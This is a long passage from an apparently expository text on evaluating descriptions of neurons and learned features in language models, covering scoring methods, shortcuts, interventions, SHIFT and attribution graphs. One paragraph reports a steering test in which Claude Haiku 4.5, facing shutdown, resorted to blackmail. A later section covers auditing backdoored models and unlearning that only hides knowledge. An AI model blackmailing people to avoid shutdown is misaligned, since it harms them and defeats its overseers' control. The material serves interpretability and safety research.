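For half of the flagged tokens to be active, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A test with 100 inactive examples can't confirm a rate that low, since even a 1% rate would produce no false alarms in more than a third of such tests. Confirming it takes thousands of inactive examples, or fewer if they are chosen to be easily confused with active ones.

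The scorer's accuracy is 95% on both kinds of sample, so the problem can't be detected from accuracy. It can be detected from the correlation between flags and activity, which falls from 0.90 on the balanced sample to 0.13 on ordinary text.

### Sanity checks for the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures for comparing a description with a unit's activations. Its example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. One of the measures, overlap, is the ratio from Network Dissection, calculated over pictures instead of pixels.

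| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the description "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat". The common test of showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether the description fits measures only recall.

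Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. Starting with a correct description's labels, which record the inputs it fits, they removed half of them at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. They then added as many random false labels as there were true ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. These are the shares of real neurons, averaged over vision and language models, for which it did:

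| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Most failures came from units that are rarely active. Suppose a description perfectly matches a unit that is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and we add 100 false labels. Half of the labels are now wrong, so precision falls from 1 to 0.5, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. But balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, falls only to 0.9995, because the 100 errors are a small fraction of the 99,900 inactive inputs.

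Five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with known roles, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, to see whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but its score fell to 0.66 on a mixture of random inputs and those that activated the neuron most strongly. The correlation in simulation scoring is therefore a good measure, but the usual choice of passages gives broad descriptions scores that are too high.

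### Writing new text from the description

A researcher can also have a language model write new passages from the description and check whether they activate the unit. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues is a lenient version that compares average activations. Generative accuracy is a stricter measure. A model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is the share that raise the unit's activation above half its highest recorded value.

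This kind of test can expose descriptions that only summarise their examples, but it favours narrow descriptions. Every new picture of a dog would activate the pets neuron, so "dog" would get a perfect score.

Adding ordinary inputs for comparison doesn't necessarily solve this. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests usually count every input that wasn't generated from the description as a non-match, although some may fit it. Researchers therefore tend to choose measures that tolerate missing labels, but these also tolerate descriptions that are too narrow. A better solution is to measure precision on new text and recall on existing text, then combine them in an F1 score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) did this for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

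### SAEExplainer

The results of such tests can also train the model that writes the descriptions. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained models to describe a learned feature directly from its direction. The model reads a fixed prompt with a placeholder token, and the method adds the feature's direction to the residual stream at that token. Training has three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of hidden units and their scores.
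2. It writes six descriptions for each of several thousand other features. A second language model writes four texts from each description, and the description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
3. For each feature, the training pairs the best description with one that usually scored at least 15% lower, and makes the model more likely to write the better one. The second and third steps then run again with the improved model.

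These are the results for generative accuracy on 300 features per layer that the models hadn't trained on:

| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |

GPT-4o mini wrote the default descriptions. Replacing it with a stronger model accounts for most of the improvement in Llama, while the training adds more in the larger Gemma.

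The model used feedback to improve its description of one Llama feature. Its first description was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the sentences based on it activated the feature strongly enough. After one round of feedback, the description mentioned shipbuilding and ship classes, and 80% of the sentences succeeded. After the second round, it mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all the sentences succeeded.

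However, the last description may be too narrow. A single strongly activating text is enough for a high score, so training rewards descriptions that cover only the feature's strongest trigger. If the feature is also active on text about other navies' ships, generative accuracy wouldn't reveal it. He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between strong activation and breadth. When they increased the number of candidate descriptions from two to ten, generative accuracy rose, but the descriptions became worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output.

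### The BERT illusion

A description can pass a test on one collection of text and fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated a unit called neuron 221. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists would write a convincing but misleading description.

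To see how common this was, they collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two people looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list contained the sentences that activated a neuron most or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and 14% of the random lists. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions in activation space also seemed meaningful, since 82% of their lists had patterns.

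Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the strongest examples from two datasets come from different regions. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction are likely to have something in common. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

The neurons in this study are the individual numbers in BERT's final vector for a whole sentence, not neurons inside an MLP block. We have less reason to expect each of these numbers to have its own meaning, as with coordinates of the residual stream. The result therefore doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally misleading. For any unit, though, the remedy is to test the description on several kinds of text, including some not used to write it.

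In 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, compared with 23% to 30% within a single dataset.

### Scores that change with the sample

Even when the text collection stays the same, a different random sample can change which descriptions look best. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored learned features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values at or below 0 mean no consistency. These are the results for Apertus-8B, an open language model:

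| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random sample of activating examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the description was reworded, but changed almost completely with a different sample. With fuzzing, paraphrasing the description was enough to change how the features ranked. This is a reason for caution about fuzzing scores for individual features, even though the test agrees well with human ratings.

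Some of the variation between text collections may arise because features are specialised. For example, a feature for programming code will score badly on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the mean detection score varied little across four text collections, from 0.655 to 0.688, but this average hid large changes in which features scored best. The ten features with the best detection or simulation scores on one random sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to choose which units to study.

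van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several random samples before comparing scores. They suggest an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5, and an overlap between the top features of at least twice the chance level. Their own experiments covered one layer in each model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact values could be different elsewhere.

### Passing the test without reading the description

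Repeating a test doesn't help if every version reveals the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) wrote simple rules that ignore both the description and the words of the passages, and ran them on public test data.

One dataset consists of Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for GPT-2 features. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's peak activation. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active in the activating passages, including weakly active ones. Inactive passages therefore have more marks on average (3.6 compared with 1.9), so a rule can distinguish the two kinds of passage by the number of marks.

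Other data have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and 91% of those that activate a feature have their peak on the middle token. OpenAI's files for simulation scoring list the five strongest passages first. Simple rules based on these patterns did better than language models that read the description:

| Data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
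|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 features | Answer no if the passage has the number of marks used for inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Simulation, stored GPT-2 passages | Predict activity only on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity only in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies and the others are correlations. The fuzzing rule has some advantage because it is given how many marks inactive passages have. But a version that infers this number from the unlabelled passages still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

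The rule for the first five passages shows that a simulation score can be well above zero without identifying any active token. Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 6 in one passage and 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.45. A description that captures only the topic of the passages with the strongest activations can score above zero in the same way.

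Chen found little evidence that language models use these shortcuts. GPT-4 was never given the order of OpenAI's files, and in the fuzzing tests, neither scoring model's answers tracked the number of marks. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage when the passage's middle token was unmarked, but such passages may be harder to judge. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, while the score from Llama 3.1 70B barely changed.

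A test on 49 features did not show that shortcuts change which features rank highest. But the test had little power, since it also missed a shortcut that Chen had planted. The results are therefore a reason to distrust the absolute level of a score, though they don't show that published rankings are wrong.

Chen recommends four changes:

- Report the best score that a rule can get without the description.
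- Cut passages so that the peak can fall anywhere.
- Mark inactive passages in the same way as active ones.
- Report separately how well a simulation predicts differences between tokens within a passage.

Another control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that each feature gets one written for a different feature. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.194 and 0.019. These scores are much lower than those on Neuronpedia's stored passages, but the gap between real and shuffled descriptions shows that the scores depend on what the description says.

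## Checking a description against what the unit causes

Suppose a neuron is active on years, and ablating it makes a language model less likely to continue "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The neuron might supply the year from which the model works out the answer, or it might only signal that the text mentions some year, which would raise the logits of four-digit numbers in general. In both cases, the description "years" fits the neuron's activations, and ablation lowers the logit of "2024".

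To test whether a unit affects the behaviour because of what the description says it represents, the researcher has to change what the unit represents and check that the output changes to match. An accurate description and a high influence score are not enough. If the neuron represents the particular year, giving it the activation it has on "2000" should move the answer towards "2001". If it only represents the presence of a year, its activation will be about the same for "2000" and the original year, and the answer should stay at "2024".

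### Four combinations of fit and influence

| Does the description fit the unit's activations? | Does the unit affect the behaviour? | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit may affect the behaviour in the way the description suggests, which an intervention can now test |
| Yes | No | The unit can help to find a certain kind of text, but it doesn't explain this behaviour |
| No | Yes | The unit belongs in the explanation, but nobody has yet said correctly what it represents |
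| No | No | There is no reason to include the unit or to trust the description |

A "no" in the second column applies only to the behaviour tested, and backup units can hide an effect. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two learned features that look alike. Both generally respond to the word "green" and related text, promote tokens related to green, and are activated most by computer code about the colour. Both are also active on the same token when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Inhibiting one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

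The second feature does matter for a different question. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, the code for the colour on a web page, inhibiting this feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The description "green" fits both features, so a researcher can't tell from it which question each one affects.

Neuron 2760 from Shone and Dunlap's study has the opposite problem, since its automated description doesn't mention that the neuron adds "John" to the output. An influence score could correctly select this neuron for a question about the fourth Gospel, but the description wouldn't show what the neuron contributes.

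### Swapping activations in GPT-2 XL

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported the first strict test of both claims, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The researchers called the test of activations the observational mode and the test of effects the intervention mode.

In the observational mode, a description has to pick out all the text that activates the neuron and no other text. The researchers chose 300 neurons at random from those whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether these fit the description.

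Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores didn't go with better results (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were high, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

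The intervention mode tests whether the neuron carries the described concept to the output:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model on a source prompt, with Y = 2000 for instance, and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on a base prompt, with Y = 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
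4. Check whether the model now gives the answer to the source prompt, "2001".

This method is a form of patching that predicts the swap will produce the answer to the source prompt. Ordinary patching counts any change in the quantity of interest as an effect, but here only that answer counts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces it.

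The researchers also swapped groups of neurons, because a network may spread a concept over many of them. They used about 80,000 neurons whose descriptions mention numbers, verbs, times or locations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they selected between 1% and 100% of the neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, and by how much more active each neuron was on the relevant words than on other words in the test prompts.

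Swapping all the neurons changed the answers on every task, so the relevant information passed through them. But the neurons chosen by description did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except on numbers. Even on numbers, the neurons chosen by description did far worse than those chosen by their activations on the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this activation measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

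If changing a single neuron doesn't change the model's answer, that is weak evidence against the neuron's description. When ten neurons all represent the year and a researcher changes one, the other nine still represent the old year, so the answer may stay the same. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the descriptions because it tests whether they can identify the whole set.

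The neurons chosen by activation tracked the concept and did influence the answers, so many of the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions linked to the concept probably didn't track it well. The problem would then be mostly a poor fit between descriptions and neurons, as the observational results also suggest. The comparison somewhat favors the activation method, though, because it could use the words in the test prompts.

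Some descriptions are also too vague to test. It is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Even a clear description of a neuron's input can fail to specify its effect. A neuron described as responding to numerical values might detect a number if the neuron is in an early layer, or help compare two numbers if it is in a middle layer. Testing these two roles requires different tasks and swaps at different tokens.

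### Predicting effects from newer descriptions

Descriptions have improved since 2023. Some now cover the unit's effect on the output, and agents can revise them after running experiments. In Goodfire's study of a much newer model, Tigges and colleagues used descriptions to simulate activations and repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron. This result links the description to the activations the model relies on, but it doesn't show what later layers do with them.

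Predicting a unit's effect is still difficult. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five learned features, chosen so that the features in a group looked alike but only one changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. The score is

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

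A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5. These are the results for different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Strongest activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating examples and output tokens, which descriptions are usually based on, were barely better than guessing. The groups were deliberately difficult, so this result doesn't mean that descriptions are nearly useless for ordinary features. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only ten groups.

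The connected features helped because most of a unit's influence passes through later units. To find them, Goel and colleagues multiply the weight between two features by a measure of how often the features are active together, which favours connections that matter on real text. They found that one of the two "green" features leads to features for hex codes and the other to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green".

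They also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence that the person responsible is having an affair. The model usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to use the evidence. Raising one of the features made it resort to blackmail, but raising the others did not. Although "desperation" would describe all of these features, the one that caused blackmail was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

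### Intervention scoring

EleutherAI's intervention scoring compares a description with the text that a model writes when a researcher changes the unit. As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* explains, the model continues each prompt once normally and once with the unit changed. A second language model, the scorer, then reads each continuation and gives the probability of the description. With d for the description, the score is

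S = average of log p(d | changed text) − average of log p(d | normal text)

Suppose a feature makes a model write about reputation. If the scorer gives the description "words about reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the changed text, the description's score is the difference in log probability, which is log 20, or about 3. A description such as "cooking" would be equally unlikely after both texts and would score about 0.

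A strong enough intervention can make almost any unit look interpretable, because the model may repeat the same word whatever the prompt. The paper therefore compares interventions of equal strength. It measures strength by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change:

divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a token's original probability, q is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. If two tokens each start at 0.5 and the intervention moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.22. If it moves them to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is 0.

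The paper tested learned features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Their descriptions scored higher than both randomly assigned descriptions and descriptions of features from an autoencoder with random weights. The advantage over the random-weight autoencoder was especially clear with stronger interventions. This is good evidence that the scores depend on both the feature and the text of the description.

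Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features that seemed hard to interpret from the text that activates them had effects that were easy to describe. For example, the feature for reputation had a detection score of only 0.6. But the comparison uses two descriptions of each feature, one written from activating text and one from the effects of interventions, so it doesn't show that a description with a high fuzzing score will be wrong about the feature's effect.

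A high intervention score also doesn't show that the unit has the same effect in ordinary use. The researcher may have set the unit to a value it rarely takes, or changed it on prompts where it is normally inactive. To explain a particular answer, the researcher still has to show that the unit contributes to that answer at its usual activation.

### Interpretable features with no effect

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found features whose descriptions fit well but which had no visible effect. They trained small two-block transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. They wrote the rules of these languages, so they could compare each feature with a known property of the text. The models followed the rules more than 99% of the time.

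The arithmetic language puts each operator before the numbers it applies to, so 2 + 3 becomes + 2 3. To produce a complete expression, the model must track how many more parts the expression needs. After "+" it needs two, after "+ 2" it needs one, and after "+ 2 3" it needs none. A sparse autoencoder trained on the first block's output had a feature that was active exactly when the expression needed one more part.

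If the model used this feature to count, setting it to its highest value should make the model stop after one more part, even when the expression needs several. Low values should have the opposite effect. Menon and colleagues sent the first block's output through the autoencoder, fixed the feature at a high, zero or negative value, and let the second block continue from the reconstruction. They report results for four unfinished expressions, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts. The model added the right number to each, whatever the feature's value.

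They got a similar result for a feature in the English language that was active only on adjectives. A noun always follows an adjective in that language, so changing the feature should change how often the model writes nouns. They tried values across the feature's whole range while the model wrote freely, but the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech hardly changed.

The model finished the expressions correctly, so it must represent the count somewhere. If the count is spread over several features, the second block could still read it from the others when one is held constant. The experiment therefore rules out that this feature alone controls the count, but the feature may still belong to a group that does.

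Menon and colleagues then tried to build causal effects into the autoencoder's training. They added a third term to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity:

L = L_reconstruction + α L_sparsity + β L_causal

L_causal = mean squared difference between g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| l₁, l₂ | the features' activations on two tokens from the same text |
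| g | the rest of the network, which turns those activations into logits |
| λ | a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture |
| α, β | constants that set the weight of each term |

For example, with λ = 0.5, activations halfway between those of the two tokens should give logits halfway between the tokens' logits. This rewards features whose changes have a regular effect on the output.

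After this training, changing the adjective feature had the expected effect. Changing the verb and adverb features also had predictable effects, but when the output changed a lot, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply.

The extra term didn't produce such features for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues suggest that the term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output. In their English language, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb never depends on the words before it, so a simple rule is enough. Counting brackets or parts of an expression requires information from earlier tokens, which the model gets through attention, and attention is much less linear.

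These models are very small and were trained on artificial text, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many features in a large language model lack effects. But they do show that a feature can be interpretable without being part of the model's mechanism.

### SHIFT

A better test of descriptions is to use them to choose an intervention and see whether it has the intended result. Marks and colleagues did this with SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted information from a classifier. SHIFT relies on their procedure for finding circuits of learned features, called sparse feature circuits.

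The procedure treats the learned features and the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as parts of the model. It estimates each part's effect with integrated gradients, keeps the parts whose effect is above a threshold, and then does the same for the connections between them. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 of these parts accounted for most of the behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

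Researchers often have to leave out much of a circuit to make it readable. To explain agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 parts remained. They described two routes among these parts. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the end of the clause help carry this information to the verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on parts that had been left out.

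For SHIFT, they used short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise either profession or gender and do equally well. They trained one on Pythia-70M's activations, then followed these steps:

1. Find the learned features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the training set. This gave 67 features.
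2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature and the tokens whose probabilities change most when the feature is ablated.
3. Judge whether the feature is relevant to profession. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women in biographies of women.
4. Set those 55 features to zero.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same training set.

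They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied only on gender would be right about profession half the time on this set. The gender column below shows how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
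| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and further training brought it close to a classifier trained on balanced data. That training used only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could have learned to rely on gender again. But its agreement with gender stayed near 50%, which suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information it could use.

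The experiment supports the influence scores and the descriptions together because neither would have been enough alone. Gender and profession always go together in the training set, so features for both can improve accuracy and have high influence scores. Without additional labels, only an interpretation of the features could distinguish the gender features from the profession features. If the features had been irrelevant to the classifier, removing them would have changed little, even if their descriptions were accurate.

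For comparison, 55 features were chosen using balanced labels because they most influenced accuracy on gender. People who read the features without such labels did just as well on profession overall, and better on the worst group.

Some of the improvement may have other causes. SHIFT removed 55 of the 67 influential features (82%), and removing 55 at random would on average also have removed 82% of those that represent gender. The profession signal might then have survived in the remaining features or in parts of the model outside the circuit. The results don't include random removals, which would show how much the descriptions added.

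The descriptions also didn't need to be very precise. A feature for "she" and a feature for women's first names both represent gender, and confusing them would have led to the same decision. Marks and colleagues themselves judged the features, and they knew that the training set confounded gender with profession. A stronger test would use judges who didn't know what kind of bias to expect.

Despite the poor result for neurons, it is still unclear whether SHIFT could work with them. Marks and colleagues abandoned the version in which people judge neurons because essentially none of the neurons were interpretable to them. But they counted individual coordinates of the residual stream and of a block's output as neurons, along with the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used to find much smaller circuits.

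### Neurons for detection, steering and audits

The second part of the Anthropic Fellows study tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough for practical use. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons based on activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. They then used the neurons without training a new dictionary of features or collecting labelled examples.

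The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers can learn from the labels how much weight to give each piece of evidence, whereas the neurons' activations were already fixed. Detection tests only when a neuron is active, so this result supports input-based descriptions but provides no evidence about the neurons' effects.

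Steering tests what a neuron's output does. When Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors directly to the residual stream, these steered the models about as well as vectors from trained methods. This is evidence that the selection process identified what these neurons add, but it doesn't show how much the written descriptions contributed and how much the J-lens readings did. It also doesn't show that the model normally uses the same neurons to produce the behaviour.

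The audits came closer to testing the whole explanation. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model, one that had received further training, with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a known problem:

- A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code.
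- Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though those outputs don't mention it.

The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that work from the weights, and also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This helps explain why descriptions of the original model's neurons can remain useful after further training.

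The other case study was about unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget material related to a cybersecurity test. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the methods whose effects generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. A researcher who looked only at the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

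## A complete example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Several research groups have traced how a language model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model may take the same steps, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin and not use Texas at all. "Texas" isn't in the question or the answer, so any evidence that the model takes both steps must be in its hidden units.

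### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its units are 30 million features learned by a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP block, whereas each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

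An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output on one prompt, and how they affected each other. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the likely next tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, define the connection from feature s to feature t as

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

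Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) is how fast the input to t changes with a_s when attention and normalisation are frozen. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and w is 0.5, the feature adds 1.5 to the input of t. As with RelP, freezing attention means the graph can't show why the model moved information between tokens.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers therefore labelled features by hand and grouped those with similar roles into "supernodes". They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also tried grouping features automatically, for example by output direction, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

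Grouping is difficult partly because the right groups depend on the prompt. For example, one of the "Texas" features is active on text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for the Dallas question, so the feature belongs with the other Texas features. For a question about courts, the legal part might matter more.

The finished graph has two main routes to the answer:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features.
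- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin" features.

"Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut. One late feature lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

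### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes a version of the model rebuilt from transcoder features, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. They inhibited each group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital. The researchers had fixed their labels and groups before these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

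But some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is guaranteed. The method holds activations fixed in the layers where it intervenes, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

In their best test, the researchers predicted that replacing the model's "Texas" features with "California" ones would change its answer to "Sacramento". They found the California features by repeating the analysis on a prompt about Oakland, where those features took the place of the Texas ones. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model did answer "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that answer, so the model can evidently find a capital from its features for the state. The test doesn't show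 how much the memorised link contributed to the original answer.

Lindsey and colleagues presented the Dallas prompt as one of their successes. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Anyone can now test such graphs on Neuronpedia by steering whole groups of features. In the site's demonstration with the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "capital" step changes the answer to "Texas".

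### 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps without training a transcoder. They wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and started each of the model's replies with "Answer:", so that the next token would begin the name of the capital.

On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits, as measured by RelP.

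They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. Such neurons seem to provide no information specific to the task, but the model may still need them to produce an answer.

Transluce had already published a description of each neuron. Using these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

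| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages, and Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in English or several languages, and statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston for one neuron, various places in Texas for the other |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Among other things, words ending in "un" |

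The groups match those in Claude partly because of how Arora and colleagues chose the neurons. They knew the earlier result and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. A different selection from the same list might have suggested other groups. The names also simplify the descriptions, since neither of the "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas.

To draw connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues calculated how much of the output passes from neuron s through neuron t:

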